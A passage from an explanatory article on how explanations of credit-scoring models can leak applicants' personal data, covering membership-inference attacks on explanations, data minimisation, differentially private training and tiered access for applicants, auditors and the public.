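Strict limits would also restrict the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for applicants, because someone checking a correction sends the same kind of request as someone mapping the model. The bank could let applicants alter only their own file and show them only "approve" or "refuse". Each request would then reveal less but still show whether a correction changes the decision.

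Protecting only one kind of output is not enough. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of MemGuard, which disguises a model's confidence scores but leaves its explanations unchanged. Attackers who used the explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. Withholding explanations does not fully solve the problem either, because attackers can run LIME on the model's decisions to generate their own.

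### Readable models and data minimisation

The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Readable models can help. The rule list that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, for example, uses only age, sex and prior offences instead of more than 130 pieces of information. Data that a lender never collects can't be leaked or mistyped. Anyone who reads a short formula can also ask why the lender keeps data that the formula doesn't use.

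But a model with few inputs may still need many people's records. Ezzeddine and colleagues tried to use fewer records by starting with a tenth of the training data and repeatedly adding the 50 records with the least certain predictions. A model that located people inside buildings reached full accuracy with 10% of the data, but the EEG model needed 77%. Leaving records out protects the people they describe, but on the EEG data counterfactuals still raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 72%. The method may also select a disproportionate number of unusual people, who were often the most exposed in earlier attacks.

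Publishing a readable model also gives everyone the whole rule. Suppose a colleague knows that the applicant earns 38,000 euros, owes 6,000 and scored 36. With the formula, the colleague can calculate 20 + 38 − 12 − 36 = 10, which means the applicant missed one payment. The bank can't take the formula back once people have copied it, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing such models for leaks before release.

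Private training may suit readable models better than neural networks. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite work by Harsha Nori and others, who trained explainable boosting machines with differential privacy and reported promising accuracy. If one borrower who missed five payments and still repaid had bent a curve upwards, the noise added during training would tend to hide that bend. This would protect the borrower's privacy and obscure a pattern that the bank shouldn't have relied on.

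### Different access for different people

Noise affects every reader equally, so it can't hide the missed payment from a stranger and still show it to the applicant. With authenticated access, the bank can give the exact entry to an applicant who proves who they are and refuse everyone else. The applicant, who is best able to recognise the mistake, can then see it clearly.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, with encryption, limits on how long the bank keeps them, and a log of who opens them. A bank might divide access like this:

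| Reader | What the bank provides | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The exact data used, exact counterfactuals and a few what-if tests | Other people's records |
| Loan officer | The score, its known weaknesses and the files of assigned applicants | All other files |
| Auditor | The model and test records, on the bank's own computers | Names, and copies to take away |
| Authority or court | Whatever it needs to check the bank's account | Nothing relevant to the case |
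| Public | The inputs the model uses, and its error rates for different groups | Explanations of individual decisions |

This arrangement also lets the bank add noise where it does least harm. The applicant has only one letter, so it needs to be exact, but an outside firm looking for general patterns in thousands of explanations can use noisy copies because the errors largely cancel out in averages.

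Access control also has weaknesses. A thief who passes the identity check gets the exact data, and a stricter check requires the bank to collect more personal data. The bank also loses control of a letter once the applicant posts it online. Auditors who work with a language model's activations need especially close supervision because they could use the activations to recover the text of applicants' letters.

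The applicant's file may also contain someone else's data, for example when a missed payment belongs to a person with the same name. The bank can show the applicant the date of the payment and the name of the lender, which should be enough for them to say that the debt was never theirs. It can withhold the other person's address and account number, and leave the credit agency to find out whose payment it was.
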